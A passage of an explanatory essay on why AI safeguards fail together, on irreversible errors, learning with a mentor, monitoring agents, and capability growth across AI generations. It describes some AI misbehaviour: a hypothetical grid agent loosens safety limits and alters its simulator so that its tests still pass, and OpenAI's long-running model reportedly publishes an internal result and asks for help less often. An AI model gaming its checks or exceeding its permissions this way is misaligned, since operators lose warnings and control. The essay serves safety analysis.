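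Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made a first attempt to find out how much those safeguards have in common. They started with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They then compared seven techniques for aligning AI against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as developers being unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques would fail under the same conditions, though the overlap varied a good deal. The analysis was theoretical, so it gives no value for β.

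Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons from the existing ones. Suppose a developer has one safeguard that fails 1% of the time. If they add a second that also fails 1% of the time and shares half of the first one's failures, both will fail together about 0.5% of the time. If the second instead fails 10% of the time, but independently of the first, both will fail together only 0.1% of the time.

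### Separate authors, similar mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, the versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310 airliner. The case for the method assumes that people who work apart will make different mistakes.

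Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

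Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. Instead, this happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always at a computer's limited precision. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university didn't explain the overlap. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

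Even programs written independently tend to fail together, just because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program has a 50% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were unrelated, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but here they do so on 0.25%, 100 times as often.

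Another possible reason, suggested by Knight and Leveson, is that testing removes unusual faults more easily than common ones. If so, a system's overall failure rate could fall as developers fix it while β, the shared part of its remaining failures, rises.

The result concerned only one small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than you would calculate by assuming that the versions fail independently, not that it never works.

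*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents used five software tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of the million further cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake. When they needed the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

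Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. But nearly a third of the groups still failed in some cases, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each. Voting had largely removed the mistakes that only one program made, and most of the remaining failures were shared.

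### Do different language models make different mistakes?

The largest study of this question is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used two public collections of multiple-choice results. One came from the company Hugging Face and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other came from Stanford's Helm project and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

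When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the Helm questions and 42% on the Hugging Face questions. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and about 13% of the time. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities. A developer who buys the two best models from two different companies may therefore find that they make the same mistakes more often than expected.

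Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because two models with nothing in common may both choose the same wrong answer if it is especially plausible. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expected and on which models and questions the study includes.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter comparison. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They scored each pair of models from 0, for no more shared errors than expected, to a maximum of 1. Even the pairs that seemed most different averaged about 0.09, and the most similar averaged about 0.17. The correlation remains after this correction, but it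 is smaller than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

Shared mistakes matter more when one model checks another, which AI developers increasingly rely on. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company or family. Such a judge misses the errors both models make, so its approval is weakest as evidence that the other model is free of those errors.

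Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its failures are correlated. AI customers face a similar choice. It is sensible for one hospital to pick the most accurate model, but if every hospital picks that model, they will all share its faults.

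Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of that overlap is reasonable, since every firm used the same job description and some people suit a job better than others. An earlier analysis by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more choice, but that it makes outcomes more variable for some.

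### When the update is the common cause

Developers who find a fault want to fix it everywhere as fast as possible, but the fix may have a fault of its own. CrowdStrike, a computer security company, regularly updates the software on its customers' machines to recognise new kinds of attack. It released one of these updates to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* reports that about 8.5 million of them crashed, seriously disrupting hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

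CrowdStrike had good reason to expect no trouble from its July update. The timeline in The Hacker News (2024) includes four earlier updates of the same type, one in March and three in April. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company relied on its March testing when it released the July update. But the software had a hidden mismatch in the number of inputs it handled, and the July update was the first to expose it. The earlier updates count as only four trials, however many machines they reached, and four trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% per update.

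CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet loaded it. Many of those that had crashed kept restarting, so the company couldn't simply send them a correction. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) records that it took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to be back online.

The CrowdStrike outage was survivable largely because the fault did not reach most computers. It crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, so they kept working. A staged rollout, starting with a small group of machines, would also have limited the damage.

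A company that hosts an AI model can make the same change to it for every user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can cause failures in several of them at once.

### What diversity buys

The same central control makes shared systems easier to repair. If a thousand clinics use one model, a report from one of them can lead to a fix for all. If each clinic has its own system, a warning from one may be useless to the others, or may never reach them, as happened with the United crew's near miss before the TWA crash. Heavy use of a single model also reveals its rare faults sooner. A fault that appears once in a million uses will appear about ten times in ten million uses of one model. If those uses are split among ten models with different faults, each fault will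 appear only about once.

Diversity also costs money. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, though language models have made each version much cheaper. A bigger problem is that the extra versions may be worse than the first.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of diversity improve reliability. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They then had groups of programs vote, and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The table gives the results for groups of five.

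| What varied within the group | Share of the possible gain when all five were the same | Share when they were mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. The pair of models whose failures overlapped least achieved 69% of the possible gain, while one pair of weak models did worse with voting. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, which solved 98% of the problems for which its programs had passed a basic check. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest a program had to handle, which is where a backup is most useful.

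Tieman and Markou's results suggest a way to choose models that are less likely to fail together. They measured how well two models' answers compress together, which reveals shared patterns in how the models write. Pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much correlated failure as pairs with the most. Differences in the meaning of the answers didn't predict correlated failure, and choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee less of it. The finding is a correlation, so nobody yet knows whether developers could make failures more independent by training models to write differently.

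Diversity can also increase the risk of ruin. The 1,000 copies were safer when they failed independently because the remaining copies could keep working. But if a single failure were enough to cause ruin, for example if one escaped system could do irreparable damage, independent copies would have a 63% chance of causing it within a month, compared with 0.1% for copies that always failed together. Building several different dangerous systems would then only add more ways to cause ruin. Diversity is much more useful among the safeguards around each system, since ruin requires all of them to fail.

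## What changes when an error cannot be undone?

When engineers can repair the damage from each failure, the total damage stays limited even if failures continue. Suppose every release causes one new problem, and engineers finish repairing it five releases later. After 100 releases, about five problems remain. If nobody can repair them, all 100 remain. Trial and error may still slow new damage, but it can't remove the damage already done.

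Some irreversible errors are survivable. For example, a hospital can keep operating after a mistake kills a patient. But even a small error can become ruinous if it destroys what people need to recover.

### How errors become permanent

Some errors kill people or destroy things that nobody can replace. Others can be repaired, but too late to prevent lasting harm. Engineers can rebuild a power station in a few years, but that doesn't help a patient who needs a ventilator tonight.

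Other errors release something that nobody can recall. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later finds a dangerous fault, it can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch. People who want to exploit the fault have good reason to keep the old version.

Dependence on an AI system can also make an error permanent. Suppose an ambulance service replaces its dispatchers with an AI system. In the first month, the service can switch the system off and call the dispatchers back. Ten years later, they have retired and nobody has trained new ones. If a fault in the system now causes one death a year, and switching it off would cause 50 deaths, switching it off would save lives overall only if the service expected to run it for more than 50 more years. None of the service's decisions looked irreversible, so it had no earlier failure to learn from.

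Finally, an error can make even a trivial fault permanent if it disables the means of repair, such as monitoring, backups or the channel that delivers updates.

### The Viking 1 lander

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. No engineer could visit it, so its designers made it able to receive new software by radio. According to NASA JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* (1980), the lander's program would keep it working until December 1994.

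NASA lost contact with Viking Lander 1 on 11 November 1982, after sending it a faulty command. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* explains that the lander's battery was wearing out, so engineers sent an update to stop it from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. According to NASA JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, engineers sent commands for several months without success. The mission ended about 12 years early.

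A critical try is a trial whose failure would prevent any further trial. The battery update was a critical try for the lander, although it looked like routine maintenance. The mistake was ordinary, and engineers could have fixed it easily on a machine they could reach.

The essay uses the case as a warning about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. It argues that remote updates helped engineers cope with the lander's distance but did not remove the problem, just as wings hold up an aircraft without making it weightless. Any fault in the update channel brought the original problem back.

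The lander's loss shows why it matters to have a second way to repair a system, though one case can't show how often repair channels fail. Many of the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage also couldn't receive a correction, but technicians could repair them in person. An AI developer has most reason to worry about updates that affect monitoring, access controls or the ability to shut a system down, and about any system that can change these things itself.

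### The Heaven or Hell problem

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve from what it observes, has a simple example of a critical try. A learner must choose between two actions and knows nothing about either. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards, and the learner cannot undo its choice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

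Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in Hell gives 0. If the learner chooses the first action with probability x, it ends up in Hell with probability x when the first action leads there, and with probability 1 − x when the second does. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. Whatever rule the learner follows, there is therefore a version of the problem in which it has at least an even chance of going to Hell and loses, on average, at least half of the available reward. Extra time doesn't help, because the first action determines all later rewards.

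A third action that changes nothing and gives a reward of 0.5 per step doesn't help much. A learner that always chose it would avoid Hell but give up half the reward it could get in Heaven. The third action is more useful if the learner can find out something about the other two while taking it.

Real developers know more than this. They can test a system in isolation, study similar ones and reason about how it works. But any confidence they have in a critical try has to come from sources like these, because trying it is not a safe way to find out whether it will work.

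### Why most guarantees assume that errors are recoverable

Learning theorists usually measure success by regret, which is the reward a good reference strategy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

Most such algorithms essentially try everything. Suppose a learner tries each of 100 actions ten times, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step. After these 1,000 steps, it has a good idea of which action is best. Over a million steps, the early losses average no more than 0.001 per step. But if one of the 100 actions permanently traps the learner in a state with the lowest possible reward, the learner is certain to take that action within the first 1,000 steps. Its average regret will then be close to the maximum because it cannot recover.

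Plaut and colleagues describe several ways researchers have avoided the problem of irreversible errors. Some periodically return the learner to its starting point, and some assume it can get from any situation to any other. Others compare the learner only with the best strategy available from its current position. A learner in Hell counts as a success on that measure, because it could do nothing better there. A company would make the same mistake if it judged each decision only against the options its earlier decisions had left open.

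Another line of research assumes that catastrophes are possible but gives the learner enough knowledge to avoid them, such as a list of the catastrophic actions or a strategy guaranteed to be safe. Developers of frontier AI rarely have either.

### Learning with a mentor

Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor for help at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do. The learner starts with no knowledge, never gets a reset, and may never meet exactly the same situation twice. It gets no other feedback, partly because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

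The learner aims to make its average regret compared with the mentor approach zero, along with the share of steps on which it asks for help. Regret is measured against a mentor who starts in the same place and then follows their own path. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven, a learner in Hell is still compared with a mentor in Heaven, even if it acts as well as it can from there.

The learner can't ask about everything, so lessons have to carry over from one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues describe a situation s as a point in a space with n dimensions. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in situation s, and let μ(s, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. They assume that for any two situations s and s′

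|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what they would do in this one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two spots far apart. An earlier proof shows that without some assumption of this kind, a learner can't guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe even with a mentor.

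The method adds a check to an ordinary learning algorithm:

1. The algorithm proposes an action, using what the mentor has shown it so far.
2. The learner checks whether it has seen the mentor take that action in a situation within a distance ε of the present one.
3. If it has, it takes the action. If it hasn't, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. It also asks at random now and then, so that the algorithm keeps improving.

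A mistake in a familiar situation adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe at that step, so the extra risk over the whole run is at most Lε times the expected number of mistakes. The learner chooses a smaller ε when it plans to take more steps, T, and so treats fewer situations as familiar. With the right choice of ε, the total extra risk shrinks towards zero as T grows, even though more steps could go wrong.

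The last part of the proof concerns reward. The safety result holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption, including the loss of access to valuable situations. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the learner also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its total regret and its total number of questions both grow no faster than

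T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

This grows more slowly than T, so both averages fall towards zero. The learner eventually performs about as well as the mentor while rarely asking for help. The proof also assumes that the mentor's behaviour comes from a known, fairly simple class of strategies.

### How the guarantee weakens

Dividing the formula by T gives T^(−1/(2n + 2)), an upper limit on the share of steps that need a question. The table shows what this means if we ignore the constants.

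| Dimensions (n) | Limit on the share of questions over a million steps | Steps before the limit falls to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

The limit rises so quickly because the learner has to cover the space of situations with examples, and the number needed grows exponentially with n. These are upper limits, so a real learner may do much better. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of examples would help considerably. But an AI agent that reads long documents, writes code and uses other software faces situations that would take a great many dimensions to describe, so the theorem guarantees very little for it within any realistic amount of time.

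The method also needs a perfect measure of how far each situation is from the familiar ones, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major unsolved problem. A learner that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask the mentor for help. The model also leaves out learning from near misses. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after surviving a bad case of food poisoning.

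### Who could be the mentor?

Plaut and colleagues have in mind mentors such as a doctor who supervises AI surgeons or a backup driver in a self-driving car. These mentors know how to do the job themselves. But developers want frontier AI partly because it might do jobs that nobody knows how to do, and for those jobs there may be no expert to ask. The theorem also guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as its mentor, so the guarantee still holds if the mentor would have chosen Hell by mistake and the learner does the same.

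However, the mentor doesn't have to know the best action. They can answer "stop" whenever they are unsure, and a learner that imitates them will be roughly as safe as they are, though it will miss many of the benefits that made the system attractive. This only works if stopping is safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway or an ambulance service that no longer has any dispatchers.

Human mentors also have limited time. On the table's figures, a million steps could require about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. At a minute per question, answering them would take about 530 hours and 8,900 hours, respectively. Developers could use another AI model as the mentor, but it might make the same mistakes as the learner. Kim and colleagues found such shared mistakes when models judged each other's answers.

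The learner must also reliably ask for help. In the theory, it asks because it is programmed to. But OpenAI's long-running model went back to its user less readily than earlier models did, so a developer can't assume that a more capable system will ask for help more often.

### Harm that comes too fast to stop

A developer might hope to catch errors with monitoring instead. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines how far this can work for AI agents in finance. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own. The numbers in their models are illustrative.

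Monitoring works well when harm builds up gradually. In one example, a trading agent starts drifting towards its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second detects the drift in about 3.5 seconds on average, which leaves plenty of time to intervene. If it checked only every 30 seconds, the same statistical test would take about 17 minutes to detect the drift, and the agent would have passed the limit long before then.

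Some harmful actions are complete as soon as they happen, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall or deleting a database that has no backup. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that such actions occur at random at an average rate Λ. The chance of at least one within a time t is then

1 − e^(−Λt)

If a firm's AI agent has a 0.1% chance each day of making an error that cannot be undone, the chance of at least one such error over 250 trading days is about 22%. In this model, adding monitors or having them check more often does not lower that chance, because they detect the action only after it is complete. The firm can lower it only by changing what the agent can do, for example by removing its permission to make payments.

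The result assumes what Nagaraj and Lee call "commit exogeneity", which means that the irreversible action takes no time and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent. Monitoring and intervention can't change that rate or whether the agent has started to misbehave. The result follows almost immediately from this assumption. The monograph's simulation builds the assumption in, so it illustrates the result without testing it.

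In practice, an agent may give some warning before it takes an irreversible action. If nine out of ten of these actions followed several minutes of strange behaviour, a monitor that halted the agent in time could prevent up to 90% of them. An action may also take time to become final. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can help if a payment takes a while to settle, but they count adding a deliberate delay as a change in the system's design.

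The result applies only to actions that come without warning and take effect at once, so it doesn't show that monitoring can never prevent irreversible harm. Developers face some actions of this kind, as OpenAI did when its long-running model made an internal result public.

If the first irreversible action is survivable, a monitor that records it can still help prevent the next one, because the developer can then remove the permission that allowed it.

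### Correcting an objective along the way

Developers can also change an agent's objective instead of its permissions. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents with a "consequentialist" objective, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. People's real preferences are too complex to write down in full, so the agent pursues an approximation.

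In one example, an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software keeps passing its tests. The agent's score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, and the simulation tests no longer warn the operators.

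Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would need to supply an enormous amount of information to make a fixed objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent. One reason is that the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective has to identify a safe choice across a vast number of possibilities. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a software agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. The basic proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version allows for similar outcomes having related values, but only in a very simplified form.

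In this model, an agent that acts at random does little harm, because causing an extremely bad outcome takes competence. Limiting the agent's capabilities can therefore keep it both safe and useful.

These results apply when the designer finalizes the agent's objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after finding it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They expect an agent to do better if its objective keeps changing as the designer watches it act, as it asks about outcomes it is unsure of, and as it learns what the designer wants from its surroundings. They leave open whether this would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

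Patching after each failure does not protect against a failure that cannot be undone. Suppose an objective has 100 loopholes, one of them ruinous, and the agent finds them in random order. The designer closes each one after the agent uses it. There is a 50% chance that the agent finds the ruinous loophole among the first 50. Even if it finds the other 99 first, the ruinous one is still open. To close it in time, the designer has to infer it from the milder ones, or the agent has to ask before using it. Asking works only if the agent realises that the designer might object and the designer understands the plan well enough to refuse.

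## What changes when the next system is unlike the last?

Closing a loophole makes one system safer, but the developer's next system may have different loopholes. Transfer is how well safety lessons from one system apply to the next. The chance of ruin can keep falling from one generation of AI to another if transfer is good, but if it is poor, developers have to start learning again with each new, more capable system.

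### Starting afresh with each generation

Suppose the first round of trial and error carries a 1% chance of ruin, and that chance falls by a fifth after each round. If every lesson carries over, the total chance of ruin over 100 rounds is about 5%. Now suppose that a new generation of systems arrives every ten rounds and none of the old lessons apply to it, so the risk goes back to 1% each time. Each generation then has a 4.4% chance of ending in ruin, and the total chance over ten generations is about 36%.

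| Where each new generation's risk starts | Rounds per generation | Chance of ruin within about 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the last generation's risk ended | 10 | 5% |
| Where the last one stood after five rounds | 10 | 6.4% |
| Where the last one stood after one round | 10 | 18% |
| Back at 1% | 10 | 36% |
| Back at 1% | 3 | 55% |

Even a little transfer between generations greatly reduces the chance of ruin. If each generation keeps the benefit of a single round, the chance of ruin never exceeds about 20%, however many generations follow. Without any transfer, ruin is eventually certain, and its probability passes one half in the sixteenth generation. But more capable systems may also start out more dangerous. If each one started out 25% more dangerous than the last, that would exactly cancel the benefit of the single round and return the chance of ruin over ten generations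 to 36%.

The last row of the table is easy to misread. Short generations are riskier over a fixed number of rounds because more of the rounds come early in a generation, when the risk is highest. But over a fixed number of generations, they are safer because there are fewer rounds. Ten generations of three rounds carry a 22% chance of ruin, less than ten generations of ten rounds. In this model, developers who want to reach a certain level of capability have no reason to spend longer on each generation unless the extra time makes the next one safer to start.

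Nobody has measured how well lessons from one frontier AI system carry over to the next. In 2026, OpenAI's older tests missed the long-running model's failures, but the company caught a similar persistence in GPT-6.1 Astra before release.

### Google DeepMind's way round the evidence dilemma

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), depends on an assumption about how AI will change from one system to the next. The plan recommends trial and error, or "observe and mitigate", for most risks. Shah and colleagues think this usually works better than rules written in advance, which can give up benefits without preventing much harm.

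They make an exception for severe harms, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. A developer can't wait for one to happen before deciding how to prevent it. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this by detonating one, so they had to rule it out by theoretical analysis.

Waiting for evidence is too dangerous, but safeguards designed before there is good evidence may turn out to be useless or even harmful. This is the evidence dilemma. Shah and colleagues propose preparing now for risks that foreseeable improvements in AI could produce, and deferring more speculative risks until people know more about the capabilities behind them. The risks they defer include those specific to superintelligence and to AI systems that edit their own weights.

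Deferring a risk is safe only if there is some warning before it arrives. Deferral therefore relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development (computing power, data and research effort), without large sudden jumps. This assumption allows for some surprises, provided that no model goes from unable to reliable at a task in a single jump, that surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable expense, and that a sudden gain affects a narrow skill rather than everything at once.

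If the assumption holds, developers can test their safety methods on each system and find the flaws that appear only as capabilities grow. Their methods don't have to work on arbitrarily powerful AI yet, only on the next few steps up in scale. Developers still need foresight, but they can get it by extrapolating from trends. Iterative deployment helps, because millions of users are likely to discover a capability the company missed.

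### How often technologies jump

Part of the case for approximate continuity comes from the history of other technologies. Katja Grace and colleagues looked for extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve, and found several events that each delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons show how large a jump can be, since the first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Still, Grace found few such events given how extensive the search was, and concluded that the chance of one in AI was relatively low.

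Shah and colleagues suggest why jumps are rare. Thousands of people working on a large problem divide it into many smaller ones. If the solution needs all the parts, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace each other, progress is a sum of many contributions, and surprises tend to average out. Researchers also usually take the easy gains first.

Even a 2% chance of a large jump in each generation would mean about an 18% chance of at least one over ten generations. The historical search also provides little evidence about a complete change in how people build AI. Shah and colleagues accept that they would have to rethink their plan if that happened.

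Their other evidence comes from AI. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Forecasts for two broad benchmarks over a tenfold increase in computing power were less accurate, missing by up to 20 points. Results on single tasks are harder to predict, but most of the reported jumps were smaller than 50 points. They found only a few cases where accuracy rose from chance to more than 90%, and in their two examples the rise came with about a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training.

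Some jumps in performance come from how people measure it. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. As its reliability on each step rises from 80% to 95% and then 99%, its success rate on the task rises from 11% to 60% and then 90%. Someone who tracked single steps would have seen steady improvement.

This is only partly reassuring. A cyberattack that needs ten steps does no damage until someone can complete all ten, so the score that jumps may be the one that matters for safety. Shah and colleagues make the same point and add that researchers often identify the smoother measure only after seeing the jump. They also warn that someone outside the company might find a better way of using a model already on the market. Every user could then gain abilities that nobody had tested.

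### Smooth progress that leaves no time to react

Approximate continuity says nothing about the calendar. Shah and colleagues explicitly leave room for AI to speed up its own development, and they use a simple growth model to show how. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. On the right, λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, then better software means more research, and I = cA. The growth rate becomes

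θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time. The tenth would take about seven weeks, and infinitely many doublings would fit within five years. In reality something would stop the acceleration first. But a developer that needs a month for each round of fixes would have time for twelve rounds during the first doubling and only one during the tenth. This would happen even though A rises smoothly with research effort and never jumps.

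Researchers don't know whether λ is greater than β for AI. The best data come from computer chess, where one estimate of λ/β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the typical estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model ignores the need for experiments, which makes its predicted progress too fast, and holds the number of computers fixed, which makes its predicted progress too slow.

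Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. They expect this to work for a while, because safety and capabilities research share many tasks, such as running experiments and creating data sets. They say it is hard to predict which kind of research will gain more in the longer term. A misaligned AI might also sabotage the safety research it was assigned.

### What the measurements show

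The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, which publishes it, the best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024 and has risen by about 14 points a year since. The change came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, while the best earlier model had scored 130.0. That single jump equaled about a year's progress at the old rate. It was tiny compared with the jumps in Grace's search that were worth a century of progress, but it started a faster trend.

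Progress then stayed close to a straight line until mid-2026. Epoch AI's trend, using data from 1 September, predicted 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 within days.

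The record was 162.5 in June and rose 11.5 points over the next five months, about twice as fast as the trend, although neither release was a large jump by itself. This is only weak evidence of a lasting change, because five months is a short period and each score could be off by around three points.

The score on a single benchmark can change much more abruptly than the index. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%. Anthropic released several models between the two, so the gain didn't come in a single step, but it took well under a year.

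METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Staff at METR, an evaluation group, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

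METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the group is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it sees no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It is also unclear how far results on well-specified tasks apply to messier work.

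These findings are compatible with approximate continuity, since AI is adding to the research effort and capabilities are rising with it. But faster progress leaves less time to learn from each generation. Suppose each round of fixes takes a month and no lessons carry over between generations. If a new generation arrives every five months instead of every ten, the chance of ruin within 100 months rises from 36% to 49%. If AI also made each round of fixes as effective as two, the chance would fall to 39%.

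Faster progress also makes it easier to pass a danger point without noticing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The dispute over the first critical try

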